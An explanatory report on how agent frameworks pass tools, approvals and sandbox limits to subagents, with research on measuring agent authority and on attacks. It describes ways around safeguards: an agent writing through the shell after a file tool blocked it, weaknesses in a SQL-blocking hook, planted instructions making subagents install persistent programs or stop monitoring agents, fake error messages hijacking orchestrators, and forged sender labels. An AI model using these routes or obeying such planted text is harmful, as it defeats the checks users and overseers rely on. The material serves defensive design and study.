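The SDK doesn't require a person to answer approval requests. The application's code approves or rejects them, and the sample in OpenAI's guide to human review approves every pending request in a loop. The sample shows how to resume a run, but if a developer copies it unchanged, the run will pause and then continue without any review. Applications built with the SDK also don't get Codex's Auto-review automatically.

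Saving a paused run also saves its run context, so a payment key stored there ends up wherever the application keeps its pending approvals. Replacing the context when the run resumes doesn't remove the key from the saved copy. It is safer to keep only the customer number in the context and have `issue_refund` fetch the key when it runs.

### Where the refund check belongs

In the handoff example, the triage agent has `find_order` and the refund agent has `issue_refund`. The refund agent can therefore issue a refund by itself, while the triage agent can do so only through the refund agent. If *E* counts only what each agent can do alone, *E*(refund) is not a subset of *E*(triage).

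The shop wants this, because if the triage agent's authority limited refunds, nobody could get one through the chat. The limit should be what the customer is entitled to, which is a refund on their own orders, up to what they paid, whichever agent they are talking to.

Suppose customer 4127 writes, "I look after customer 9002's account. Please refund their order 350." The triage agent accepts this claim and transfers the conversation to the refund agent. The refund agent may well accept it too, because the conversation history shows that another agent already has. Neither model has independent evidence of who the customer is.

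The check therefore belongs in the code of `issue_refund`, where it runs on every route to the payment. The model supplies only the order number and amount, and the code takes the customer number from the run context. The code then confirms that the order belongs to that customer, that the amount is no more than the customer paid minus earlier refunds, and that a manager has approved any refund above the limit. Order 350 belongs to customer 9002, so the tool refuses the refund even though both models were wrong.

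The other controls can reduce the number of bad requests, but none can replace this check. Telling the triage agent to transfer only genuine claims relies on its judgment. Hiding the handoff from visitors who haven't logged in is useful, but it doesn't stop customer 4127, who has logged in. An input filter only changes what the refund agent reads. For workflows in which a manager agent calls specialists, OpenAI similarly advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

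The refund tool is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's story, because it has the shop's authority to make payments but receives requests from someone with much less authority. Checking the customer's identity establishes whose authority should decide each request. A tool guardrail could do the same check if every agent with the refund tool has the guarded version.

### A clean tool list for each agent, but no ceiling

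Separate configuration has advantages. A reviewer can tell at once from the triage agent's definition that it has no payment tool. The refund agent doesn't inherit tools that someone added to the triage agent for another purpose.

The protection doesn't work in the other direction. Let *S*(*a*) be the tools on agent *a*'s own list, and let *R*(*a*) be the tools that a conversation starting with *a* can eventually reach. Then

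*R*(*a*) = the union of *S*(*b*) over *a* itself and every agent *b* reachable from *a*

An agent is reachable if a chain of handoffs or tool calls leads to it. In the support chat, *S*(triage) = {find_order}, but *R*(triage) = {find_order, issue_refund}. If another developer lets the refund agent hand off to an account agent that can delete accounts, *R*(triage) also includes deletion, although nobody edited the triage agent and *S*(triage) is still {find_order}.

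A framework would need an extra rule to prevent this, such as refusing any handoff to an agent with tools the sender lacks. OpenAI's SDK has no such rule, and adding one would block the refund handoff. A developer can calculate *R* for the agent that answers the public and compare it with what a member of the public should be able to cause. *R* is an upper bound, because checks inside the tools and conditions on handoffs rule out some outcomes.

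PraisonAI, another agent framework, does enforce a ceiling. According to PraisonAI's *Handoff tool policy*, from June 2026, a receiving agent keeps only the tools that the sending agent also has:

*T* = *S*(target) ∩ *S*(source)

The policy also removes any tools the developer has blocked. It suits cases where a gatekeeper shouldn't be able to run code by transferring a request to an automation agent. In the web shop, it leaves the refund agent with {issue_refund} ∩ {find_order}, which is empty, so it can't refund anything.

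PraisonAI advises adding the missing tool to the source agent. For refunds, that would give the payment tool to the agent that talks to every visitor, which the shop was trying to avoid. The alternative is `passthrough` mode, which lets the receiving agent keep its own tools. PraisonAI reserves this mode for older code and for cases where a developer deliberately delegates to an agent with tools the source agent lacks. Refunds fit the second use, as long as the payment tool checks the customer.

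The first code example on the same page doesn't match the rule. The triage agent has no tools, so under the rule the automation agent would have none after the handoff, but according to a comment in the example, it will keep its search tool. This mismatch is a good reason to follow PraisonAI's recommendation to test that a gatekeeper can't use tools it doesn't hold.

OpenAI recommends starting with one agent and adding specialists only when they need different instructions, tools or policies. Each extra agent adds a tool list to maintain and possibly another place where someone must give approval. The refund agent is justified because it exists to keep the payment tool separate, but an agent that only changes the tone of the reply probably isn't.

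### Deep Agents inherits settings, then replaces them

LangChain's Deep Agents library works more like a coding agent. The main agent delegates through a tool called `task`, waits for the subagent to finish and receives only its final result. According to the November 2026 edition of LangChain's *Subagents*, a custom subagent inherits the main agent's tools, approval rules and file permissions by default. If the subagent's definition sets any of these, that setting overrides the inherited one.

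An override can narrow or widen a subagent's authority. In LangChain's example, the research subagent has a web search tool that the main agent doesn't have. Overrides can also add or remove approval requirements. If the main agent must ask before sending an email, a subagent's definition can let it send one without asking.

A subagent's list of file permissions replaces the parent's entirely, which makes mistakes easy. Suppose the main agent has a rule against writing to `/finance`, and a developer gives a report-writing subagent a single rule that allows it to write to `/reports`. The `/finance` rule no longer applies to the subagent, though the developer may think they have only added a rule. The subagent's list has to repeat every restriction that should still apply.

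Custom subagents don't inherit middleware, the code a developer adds around an agent's model and tool calls. LangChain gives logging and rate limits as typical uses. If middleware limits the main agent to 100 calls to a paid service, a custom subagent with the same tool isn't subject to that limit unless the developer adds the middleware to it too.

The Python documentation also describes separate middleware for limiting a subagent's file tools, which suggests that a short `tools` list may not remove them. A developer who wants a subagent without file access should therefore restrict both the `tools` list and the file tools. Deep Agents also adds a general-purpose subagent with file tools unless the developer disables or replaces it. As in Claude Code, defining a narrow custom subagent doesn't stop the main agent from choosing a broader one.

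A Deep Agents subagent normally receives only its task. A fork starts with the parent's conversation history and state, but unlike a fork in Claude Code, it can have its own tools, file permissions and approval rules. A developer could therefore let a fork continue the parent's investigation without giving it the parent's tool for restarting servers. LangChain still described forks as a beta feature.

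For more complicated work, a developer can build the subagent in LangGraph, LangChain's lower-level library for workflows, and use it in Deep Agents. The Deep Agents entry for such a subagent has no fields for tools, approvals or file permissions, so the developer must put those controls in the workflow. In LangChain's example, the main agent can search the web, but the data-analysis subagent has no tools.

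LangChain subagents that run as tools return their results to the main agent and don't normally talk to the user. A developer can still add an interrupt inside a subagent, which pauses the work to ask the user something. Deep Agents' approval rules also need a checkpointer, which saves the agent's state so it can resume after the user answers.

LangChain describes the security model of Deep Agents as "trust the LLM". The agent can do anything its tools allow, so developers should enforce limits in the tools or the sandbox. As in the refund example, the web shop can put the check inside `issue_refund`, where it applies to the main agent and to any subagent that inherits the tool.

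### Microsoft Agent Framework and Inspect

Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, represents handoffs as a graph. In a Python example from Microsoft (2026), the developer makes triage the starting agent and adds handoffs from it to the billing and technical support agents. If triage answers the user, the conversation pauses until the next message. If triage calls a handoff tool, control moves to billing or technical support. The developer can make the connections one-way, so that triage can hand the customer to billing but billing can't hand the customer back.

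The graph limits which agents a conversation can reach but, like OpenAI's handoff list, doesn't limit what each agent can do. To find *R*(triage), a developer has to follow the arrows from the triage agent and read the tool list of every agent along the way.

The framework also supports agents as tools. According to Microsoft's *Agents as tools*, each such call runs the full inner agent, which may call its own tools. The outer agent's tool list shows the inner agent only as a single tool, as with the SDK's Codex tool.

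Developers set approval requirements on individual functions. In C#, a developer wraps a function in `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction`, and the program that called the agent must get an answer from the user and pass it back in a new run. The requirement applies only to the wrapped version, so if the refund agent gets the wrapped version of `issue_refund` and a newer returns agent gets the plain function, only the refund agent has to wait for approval.

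This mechanism works when the framework's own client runs the tools. Agents built in Copilot Studio, and those that connect through the A2A protocol for communication between agents, run on a remote service, and Microsoft says developers configure their capabilities there. A shop that hands customers to a payment company's remote agent would therefore need to set the approval rule on the remote service or keep the payment tool in its own application.

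Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI systems, sets tool access by subagent type. In UK AISI's *Deep Agent*, the general subagent inherits its parent's tools, while the research and planning subagents get three tools for reading, listing and searching files. Each subagent starts with a message history that contains only its task.

### Framework defaults compared

The OpenAI entries combine documentation from February to November 2026, the Deep Agents entries describe the November edition, and the Microsoft handoff is from May.

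| Framework and pattern | Receiving agent's default tools | What it shares with the sender | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoff | Its own list | The full conversation and the run context | Set per tool; pauses the whole run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, agent as tool | Its own list | One string by default | Before the agent call, before its tool calls, or both |
| Deep Agents, ordinary subagent | The main agent's tools, unless it sets its own | The delegated task | Inherited; the subagent's setting overrides it |
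| Deep Agents, fork | The main agent's tools, unless it sets its own | The conversation, state and skills | Inherited; the fork's setting overrides it |
| LangGraph workflow used as a subagent | Whatever the developer builds into it | The delegated task, or the message history in fork mode | Interrupts inside the workflow |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, handoff | The tools its developer gave it | Control of the user's conversation | Set per function |

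## Does a read-only research subagent hold less authority than its parent?

A read-only research subagent often holds less authority than its parent, but the label "read-only" doesn't guarantee it. A subagent with no shell usually holds much less. One that keeps an unconfined shell may be able to change everything its parent can, even if a developer has removed all its editing tools.

OpenAI advises developers to use parallel agents first for work that is mostly reading, such as exploring code, and to take more care when several agents write, because their edits can conflict. The two main ways to make a research subagent read-only are to remove its editing tools or to let it run commands but have the operating system block writes.

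### Removing the editing tools

Claude Code denies its Explore and Plan subagents the `Write` and `Edit` tools, and OpenCode's Explore subagent cannot use editing tools either. How much this limits a subagent's authority depends on its remaining tools, as several of Anthropic's examples show.

In one walkthrough, Anthropic asks Claude to create a read-only subagent called `code-improver`, which gets `Read`, `Grep` and `Glob`. None of these tools can change a file. Another example, `safe-researcher`, has the same three tools plus `Bash`. Anthropic says it "can't edit files, write files, or use any MCP tools". It has no dedicated tool for editing or writing files, but it can do both through `Bash`. A third example, `no-writes`, loses only `Write` and `Edit`, so it also keeps `Bash`.

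Anthropic describes the tools of Explore and Plan as read-only but doesn't list them all, so it is unclear from the description whether either subagent has a shell. A developer who needs to be sure can define a subagent named `Explore` with only `Read`, `Grep` and `Glob`, and Claude Code will use it instead of the built-in one.

The examples in OpenCode's October 2026 documentation vary in the same way. One `reviewer` may neither edit files nor run shell commands, while a second `reviewer`, defined in another file format, is denied only editing. An agent called `explainer` has no permission rules, only an instruction not to edit files. The narrowest example denies every action except reading inside `src/`, so the agent also can't read an `.env` file in the project's top folder.

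### Why a shell matters so much

A shell lets an agent write files without the harness's editing tool, so any path checks inside that tool don't apply. Li and colleagues saw this happen in Gemini CLI, whose file tool blocks writes outside the project folder even when the user has turned approvals off. They asked the agent to write a file outside that folder, with no attacker involved. In all five runs, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Because the researchers had asked for the file, the result is only weak evidence about whether a research agent would write something unprompted. But it does show that when one tool blocks an agent trying to finish its task, the agent may respond by trying another.

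Taking the shell away prevents this. Some research needs a shell, though, so developers also try to filter the commands.

### A filter on commands: the database reader

Anthropic's database subagent, `db-reader`, relies on such a filter. Its only tool is `Bash`, and a hook runs a script before each command. The script searches the command for seven SQL words: `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `DROP`, `CREATE`, `ALTER` and `TRUNCATE`. If it finds any of them as a whole word, in upper or lower case, it exits with code 2. Claude Code then blocks the command and sends the subagent a message that only `SELECT` queries are allowed.

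As long as the script works, the hook guarantees that no shell command containing one of those words will run, regardless of the model's input or reasoning. An instruction in the prompt can't guarantee this. Li and colleagues explain the difference using James Anderson's 1972 criteria for an access-control mechanism: nothing can bypass it, the program it controls can't tamper with it, and it is simple enough to verify. They judge that rules in a system prompt fail all three. Hooks can meet the first two because they run outside the model, but only for the routes they cover.

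The guarantee applies to the text of a command, but the developer wants to protect the data. In these examples, `psql` is PostgreSQL's command-line program.

| Command | What the hook does | Effect if the command runs |
|---|---|---|
| `psql shop -c "SELECT total FROM orders"` | Lets it pass | Reads data |
| `psql shop -c "UPDATE orders SET total = 0"` | Blocks it | Changes every order |
| `psql shop -c "SELECT * FROM log WHERE action = 'delete'"` | Blocks it | Only reads data |
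| `psql shop -f report.sql` | Lets it pass | Runs whatever SQL the file contains |
| `rm tax.py` | Lets it pass | Deletes a file |

Even a `SELECT` can change data if it calls a stored function that does so. A command that passes the hook must still pass the session's other permission checks, so the user may be able to refuse `rm tax.py`. In a permissive mode, Claude Code may run it without prompting the user.

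The script can also stop working without anyone noticing. On macOS and Linux, the hook blocks nothing if the script file isn't executable. The script uses `jq` to extract the command, so if `jq` is missing, it searches an empty string and allows every command. Claude Code skips the hook if the user hasn't trusted the project folder. The subagent may also be able to rewrite the script through its shell, because the script is stored in the project.

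A read-only database account is a stronger control. The database rejects the `UPDATE` whether it arrives on the command line, in a file or from a program. The hook still catches honest mistakes early. Neither control protects `tax.py`, so the developer also needs to sandbox the shell or replace it with a tool that can only send queries.

### Limiting the process instead

Codex can keep the shell available and run its commands in a sandbox, as it does for the read-only `reviewer` in OpenAI's code-review example. The sandbox doesn't need to recognise a command to restrict it, so it stops `reviewer` from overwriting `tax.py` with either a script or `cp`. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that commands also have no network access by default.

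This control matches the goal better than a list of forbidden words. But a Codex subagent may still be able to ask for permission to leave the sandbox, and the user's live settings can override the settings in its file. A file sandbox also doesn't limit what a remote service does. If `reviewer` inherits a connection to the issue tracker, closing an issue changes data on the tracker's server, not the local disk. To make the reviewer read-only there too, a developer has to limit its tracker tools or login.

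### Measuring authority by outcomes

Tool lists and sandbox settings are hard to compare across products. Chen and colleagues developed AuthorityLens to compare the outcomes agents can bring about, whichever tools they use. They defined 599 outcomes in seven themes and applied the method to 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI.

The largest theme, files and content, has 146 outcomes. The others cover execution environments such as shells (107), software development and delivery (99), host and network operations (83), business applications (62), identity and access (57), and data systems (45). Each outcome has its own test of completion. Reading an `.env` file counts only if the agent obtains the contents, not just the file's name. Replacing a credential requires activating the new one and retiring the old one.

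The researchers read a fixed version of each product's source code from August 2026. They also ran the operations in test environments with synthetic data and credentials, and supplied the approval decisions themselves. They had to settle each of 599 outcomes under each of 13 configurations, for a total of 7,787 cases.

For each case, they looked for the minimal coalitions, which are groups of participants, human or AI, that can bring about the outcome but couldn't if any member left. If a Codex agent can delete a file inside the project by itself, the minimal coalition is {agent}. The group {agent, user} could delete it too, but it isn't minimal, because the agent doesn't need the user. If the file is outside the project and the sandbox blocks the agent until the user approves, the minimal coalition is {agent, user}.

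Participants come and go as a session runs, so the researchers collected the minimal coalitions from every state a configuration allows. They then calculated three measures. System authority is the share of the 599 outcomes that some coalition can bring about. Authority separation is the average size of the smallest coalition, over the outcomes that are possible. Principal authority is a score for one participant, *p*:

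*a*(*p*) = (1/599) × Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*), summed over all 599 outcomes *x*

Here *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for *x* that includes *p*. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two. It scores 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition for that outcome.

In Codex's Ask mode, which sends approval requests to the user, the main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user. The other two, changing a password and switching the group an existing session belongs to, are impossible in that mode. The main agent's score is therefore

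*a*(agent) = (318 × 1 + 279 × 1/2 + 2 × 0) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 ≈ 0.764

The user is needed for only the 279 shared outcomes and scores 139.5/599, or about 0.233.

The next table gives the number of participants each outcome needs. "Review" means that Gemini CLI's optional reviewing model, called Conseca, is switched on.

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Impossible | Main agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
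| Codex Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.764 |
| Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default, review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.364 |
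| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo, review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Plan, review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.071 |

Moving Codex from Ask to Full Access adds only two possible outcomes, but the agent no longer needs the user for the other 279. The two planning modes show how much the shell matters. OpenCode's Plan blocks ordinary file editing but keeps the shell, and can still produce the same 537 outcomes as Build. Gemini's Plan removes the shell, and possible outcomes fall from 552 to 76.

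Chen and colleagues also found ways around the command checks in Codex and OpenCode. Codex's sandbox still protected files outside the project, but OpenCode had no sandbox.

### What the subagents scored

| Configuration | Subagent | Its score | Main agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask or Auto | Spawned agent | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | Spawned agent | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build or Plan | Explore | 0.896 | 0.896 |
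| Gemini Default | Generalist | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default | Investigator | 0.115 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Yolo | Investigator | 0.115 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Plan | Investigator | 0.115 | 0.121 |

Chen and colleagues scored ordinary Codex subagents, which have their parent's approval settings and sandbox. They did not score a custom agent like OpenAI's `reviewer`, whose configuration file sets a read-only sandbox.

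OpenCode's Explore is the clearest case of a read-only label that doesn't narrow authority. In the audited version, it couldn't use the editing tool but had an unsandboxed shell, so it could bring about all 537 outcomes available to the main agent. It could even open an `.env` file with the built-in reading tool without the user's approval, while the main agent needed approval to do so.

The 0.896 score may not apply to the newer OpenCode V2. In July 2026, OpenCode listed five tools for V2's Explore: `read`, `glob`, `grep`, `webfetch` and `websearch`. If Explore has no shell, as this list suggests, it should have far less authority than the subagent the researchers tested.

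Removing tools can greatly reduce a subagent's authority. Gemini's Investigator has built-in tools for reading and searching but no shell. It can bring about 69 outcomes, for a score of 69/599 ≈ 0.115. Another Gemini subagent, CLI Help, can only consult internal documentation and scores zero.

The Investigator has less authority than its parent, but the size of the gap depends on whether one counts outcomes that need the user's approval. In Default mode, the main agent can bring about 552 outcomes if the user cooperates but only 79 alone, which is close to the Investigator's 69. In Yolo mode, where the main agent rarely asks the user for approval, it can bring about 545 alone, so the gap is much larger. Removing tools therefore reduces unsupervised authority most when the parent runs with few approvals.

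These scores give every outcome equal weight. Reading a stored password counts as much as listing the files in a folder, so a low score can still include a few very damaging outcomes. The scores describe what an agent could do in particular versions of the products, without estimating how often it would. If the researchers missed a route to an outcome, a subagent's true score could be higher.

### Extra agents can copy authority without adding a check

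Chen and colleagues distinguish two effects of adding an agent. Under replication, the new agent can bring about the same outcome independently. Under separation, the existing agent can no longer bring it about without the new one. For a single outcome, with a main agent *A*, a child *B* and a reviewer *R*, the scores are:

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| *A* works alone | {*A*} | *A*: 1 |
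| *A* and *B* can each do it | {*A*}, {*B*} | *A*: 1, *B*: 1 |
| *A* needs *R*'s approval | {*A*, *R*} | *A*: 1/2, *R*: 1/2 |

If a Codex agent in Ask mode starts ten ordinary children, the parent and each child score 0.764. The session can't do anything new, but eleven agents can now misread a task or follow a planted instruction. The parent doesn't have to take part in what a child does after launch, so the researchers treat the launch as preparation and leave the parent out of the child's coalitions.

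In Yolo mode, Gemini's reviewing model lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and scores 0.450 itself, while the same 552 outcomes remain possible. But a reviewer that approves everything would get the same score as a careful one, because the score depends only on whether the reviewer's approval is necessary.

A research subagent that checks its parent's work limits the parent's authority only if the parent can't proceed without the subagent's approval. In the web shop, a read-only reviewer might warn that an edit to `tax.py` is wrong. If the parent can ignore the warning and save the edit, the parent's authority is unchanged.

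### What a read-only sandbox still allows

Codex's Auto mode uses a reviewing agent called Guardian, which has its own shell. Guardian runs under a read-only profile and can't request wider access, so it is the closest thing to a sandboxed research subagent that Chen and colleagues measured. It could cause 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself, compared with 318 for the main agent.

Most of Guardian's outcomes (104) involved reading, but 27 changed something, despite the profile's name. Guardian could alter the settings of a shell that was already running (18 outcomes) and change the state of a terminal (six). The other three changes were forcing a file's data to disk, removing a block of shared memory, and undoing uncommitted changes in a database. The remaining three outcomes were reading login records and two operations that worked only because the test gave Guardian administrator rights.

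The database case matters most in practice. The test gave Guardian a channel to an already open database connection, and Guardian used that channel to cancel the pending changes without opening a new network connection. A read-only sandbox controls writes to files, but an open connection can carry instructions to a program outside the sandbox. A developer who wants a read-only research subagent should therefore start it without connections or running shells left over from other work.

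The sandbox still did its main job. Guardian's attempts to delete files failed in the ordinary tests, where it had no administrator rights.

### Testing children in running products

Chen and colleagues compared authority across hundreds of outcomes. Li and colleagues tested only one action, writing a file outside the project folder, but they started subagents in the actual products to test it. The test was part of a set of thirteen experiments in their paper *Ring-0 by Default*, named after the most privileged level of a processor. The paper argues that agents have acquired most functions of an operating system without its internal protections.

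Each run used a new container with no internet access and no one to answer prompts. The three permission modes were the default, one that allows edits, and one that bypasses approvals.

In some experiments the model, gpt-6.1-sol, chose its own actions. To test inheritance, the researchers replaced it with a script that issued the product's tool calls, so the result depended on the harness and not on what a model would attempt. They judged each run by inspecting the container afterwards. This was necessary because in one case a tool reported that it had deleted something when the product had refused the command.

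In all 45 runs, the child could write outside the project exactly when its parent could. The parent's mode determined this access for both, and starting a subagent neither narrowed nor widened it.

The researchers calculate that the true rate for one combination of product and mode could be as low as 57%, because they ran each combination only five times. But scripted runs vary little by chance, so agreement across all nine combinations is stronger evidence than agreement among repeats of the same one.

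The experiment supports the Codex scores in AuthorityLens and extends the finding to Claude Code. It doesn't contradict Gemini's low score for the Investigator, because Li and colleagues report results by product and mode and don't compare subagents whose tools are restricted. They also tested only one kind of write, so a subagent could match its parent on that write and still differ in which services it can log in to.

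### Reading, sending and reporting

Even a subagent that can't change anything may be able to read secrets. A search tool that covers the whole project also covers its `.env` file, which may hold the password to the live database. Removing `Edit` doesn't prevent this. The developer has to restrict reading as well, either with rules like OpenCode's `src/` example or by giving the subagent a copy of the project without the secrets.

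If the subagent also has network access, it can send out what it has read. A request to fetch a web page can carry data in the address, so the subagent doesn't need a file-upload tool. V2's Explore, as OpenCode described it in July, can read files and fetch web pages, so it could send out data this way even without permission to edit.

Li and colleagues tested part of the route by asking agents to fetch a page from a machine on an internal network. The built-in fetch tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination first, but a shell command could reach the machine in both products and in Codex. When a real model chose the actions, Codex's agent reached the machine in all five runs, Gemini CLI's reached it in one of five, and Claude Code's never tried. All three agents used the same model, and the researchers suspect that differences in the prompts and tools explain the different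 results. The tests measured access to the machine, and no agent leaked a secret to it. By default, Codex gives commands no network access, which blocks this route unless the user changes the setting.

A subagent without network access can still pass a secret to its parent. If a code-search subagent quotes a password in its report, the password enters the parent's context, and the parent may have network access.

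The report can also affect what the parent does. Suppose the searcher reports that nothing uses `tax_old.py`, but the checkout page does. The parent deletes the file, and customers can no longer pay. The searcher had no permission to delete anything, yet its mistake led to the deletion. The same could happen if text planted in a file shaped the report.

AuthorityLens doesn't count this outcome toward the searcher's score. The parent could have deleted the file alone, so the searcher isn't a necessary member of the coalition. This is a reasonable way to measure permission, but a score such as the Investigator's 0.115 therefore leaves out influence over a more powerful agent.

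Harnesses label each report with its sender, which helps the parent tell a subagent's claims from the user's instructions. Li and colleagues had a subagent write a false sender label in its report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a format that kept the label from passing as a real one. In Codex CLI, the false label looked the same as a genuine one. The researchers didn't test whether the false label changed the parent's behaviour.

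A report can also be false even if its label is correct. Before deleting `tax_old.py`, the parent can search for the file's name itself and run the checkout tests.

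## What can an attacker do through inherited permissions?

An attacker who gets one agent to read a planted instruction can often reach others, because agents in a session share access and act on each other's text. A misled parent can pass its instructions and some or all of its access to the children it starts. A child that reads hostile text can also mislead its parent through the report it returns, and the parent then acts with authority the child never had.

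If the main agent in the web shop reads a planted instruction and then starts a fork, the fork has both the instruction and the parent's tools. A code searcher that reads the instruction can't edit anything, but its report may mislead the parent, as the mistaken report about `tax_old.py` did.

Researchers have carried out attacks in both directions in test environments. Their results show which attacks the software fails to stop, but not how often attackers succeed against real users.

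### From a misled parent to its children

Cai and colleagues assume that an attacker has already taken over one agent and ask how far the damage can spread. They model the agents as a tree with the main agent at the root. Each subagent has one parent, a role, a set of abilities such as starting or stopping other agents, and a memory that it may have copied from its parent. A secure system should keep three rules, which they call invariants:

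- An agent may stop only its own direct children, although the main agent may stop any agent.
- A child's memory may hold only what its memory setting allows, which is all of the parent's memory, a selected part or none.
- A child may use only the tools and services that its role requires.

The memory rule matters most for downward attacks. If every launch copies the parent's whole memory to the child, an instruction planted in the main agent's memory also reaches its children, their children and so on. The proof repeats this step for each generation, so the result applies only where a product copies the whole memory. In OpenClaw, that means subagents attached to a messaging thread, since ordinary subagents start with a clean context by default.

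The researchers demonstrated four weaknesses in OpenClaw 3.13. They kept most of its default settings but turned on command-line access.

Researchers tested inherited memory by telling the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained a keyword. They then started a subagent to tell jokes about history and sent it the keyword. The subagent read out the file, although nobody had given it that rule directly.

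Another subagent, started for an unrelated purpose, followed instructions to run a disguised program and make it start at every login. OpenClaw didn't block any step or ask for approval, and the program ran again after a restart. This subagent had no more access than its parent, but far more than its role required.

In the test of stopping other agents, a subagent that reported the price of bitcoin followed instructions in a message and shut down a second subagent that was tracking the price. An attacker could use the same method to shut down a subagent that checks other agents' work.

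The last weakness is out-of-date information. The main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe, and the record stayed the same after a subagent changed the file. Cai and colleagues also argue that a subagent can keep following a planted instruction after someone has removed it from the main agent's memory. That follows if the subagent has its own copy of the instruction, but the file test didn't cover this case.

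| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Child inherits the parent's whole memory | Demonstrated | Narrower: the child starts with a prompt for its role |
| Child has tools its role doesn't need | Demonstrated | Present, but harder to exploit |
| Parent and child act on out-of-date information | Demonstrated | Present |
| Child can stop a sibling | Demonstrated | Doesn't arise, because neither has long-running conversational subagents |

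Agent Zero is another open-source agent framework. Cai and colleagues attribute the advantage of Agent Zero and Hermes mostly to their having fewer features. If either project adds conversational subagents, it could gain the weaknesses it now lacks.

The attacks also worked with models from five more vendors: MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. This suggests that changing the model won't fix the problem. The researchers report no success rates, and they gave the agents the harmful instructions themselves. The tests therefore show what OpenClaw permits once an attacker controls an agent, but not how hard it is to gain that control.

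An attacker who moves from a parent agent to a subagent with the same authority gains a second agent, which may keep working after the user corrects the first. If the subagent has more authority, such as its own database login, the attacker also gains access that the parent lacked. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal task instructions and carries them out within its own permission settings.

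### A registry that limits what a parent can grant

As a defence, Cai and colleagues propose an Agent Capability Registry. When a parent starts a child, the registry records which tools the child's role needs and which other agents it may stop. Nobody can change these entries afterwards. The harness checks every call against them and blocks any that isn't listed. A parent can't grant a tool or ability that it doesn't have.

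The history subagent's entry would not include a shell, so the harness would refuse any shell command from it, no matter what the subagent had read. The limit on grants would also stop a misled parent from gaining access through its children. But the limit would block the web shop's refund handoff, as PraisonAI's default policy does.

The researchers prove that a child under the registry can use only its registered tools and abilities. This follows almost directly from the design, provided every call goes through the check. The proof covers the tool list, *T*, but not effective authority, *E*, so a child whose role needs a shell still needs a sandbox. A child with an unconfined shell might stop a sibling by ending its process, without using the ability that the registry controls.

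Cai and colleagues propose two further defences for memory. One labels each part of the parent's memory by sensitivity and gives a child only the parts its role may see. This depends on accurate labels, since an instruction planted in a part that every role may read would still get through. The other keeps a shared log of corrections, which a child checks before acting on anything it remembers. They explain how each defence would have stopped the matching attack, but they present all their defences as designs, not tested software.

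### From a child's report to its parent

An orchestrator decides what to do next based on the progress and errors its subagents report. An attacker can exploit this by planting text that looks like an error message and recommends an unsafe next step. The subagent that reads the text passes it on as it would a real error. The orchestrator then assigns the unsafe step to an agent that can run code.

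Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call this control-flow hijacking and compare it to the confused deputy problem. The reading agent doesn't have to do anything forbidden. The attacker's request looks like a report from a trusted agent by the time it reaches the orchestrator.

They tested the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page, and the attack counted as successful if the system ran the attacker's program. For each model and orchestrator, they tried three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, with ten attempts at each combination.

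| Framework | Success with GPT-4o | Average across models | Older prompt injection attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, three orchestrators | 58–73% | 58–64% | 0–1% in the two tested |
| CrewAI | 62% | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 45% | 0% |

The highest rate was 100%, for GPT-4o mini with one of the AutoGen orchestrators. These models are now old, and newer Claude models resisted almost every prompt injection in Trajectory Labs' tests, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism remains relevant because orchestrators still plan around their subagents' reports.

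Subagents didn't always stop the attack when they detected it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program. Giving the reading agent fewer tools wouldn't have helped either, because the attack used another agent's tools. Jha, Triedman and two other researchers examined defences against the attack in a follow-up paper for ICLR 2026.

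### What Claude Code's report scan can catch

Claude Code's scan of subagent reports flags imitated system messages and mentions of permission settings. A false error message in ordinary prose contains neither, so it would probably reach the main agent without a warning line.

A background subagent's report arrives in a notification marked as an automated event, so the main agent has less reason to treat it as a message from the user. The label helps less when the report contains a false error, because the main agent can correctly identify the source and still accept the error as true.

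Anthropic warns that the scan isn't a substitute for restricting what a subagent can access. When an attack passes from a subagent up to its parent, the parent's restrictions matter at least as much, because the parent performs the harmful action.

### Tracking where information came from

A defence can also judge a report by its origin rather than its wording. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with SEAgent, a system that uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what is allowed and the agents can't change it.

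In SEAgent, the operator first labels each tool by what it does, how sensitive it is and whether its output comes from a verified source. Agents and databases get similar labels. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks whether the path leading to that tool matches a rule.

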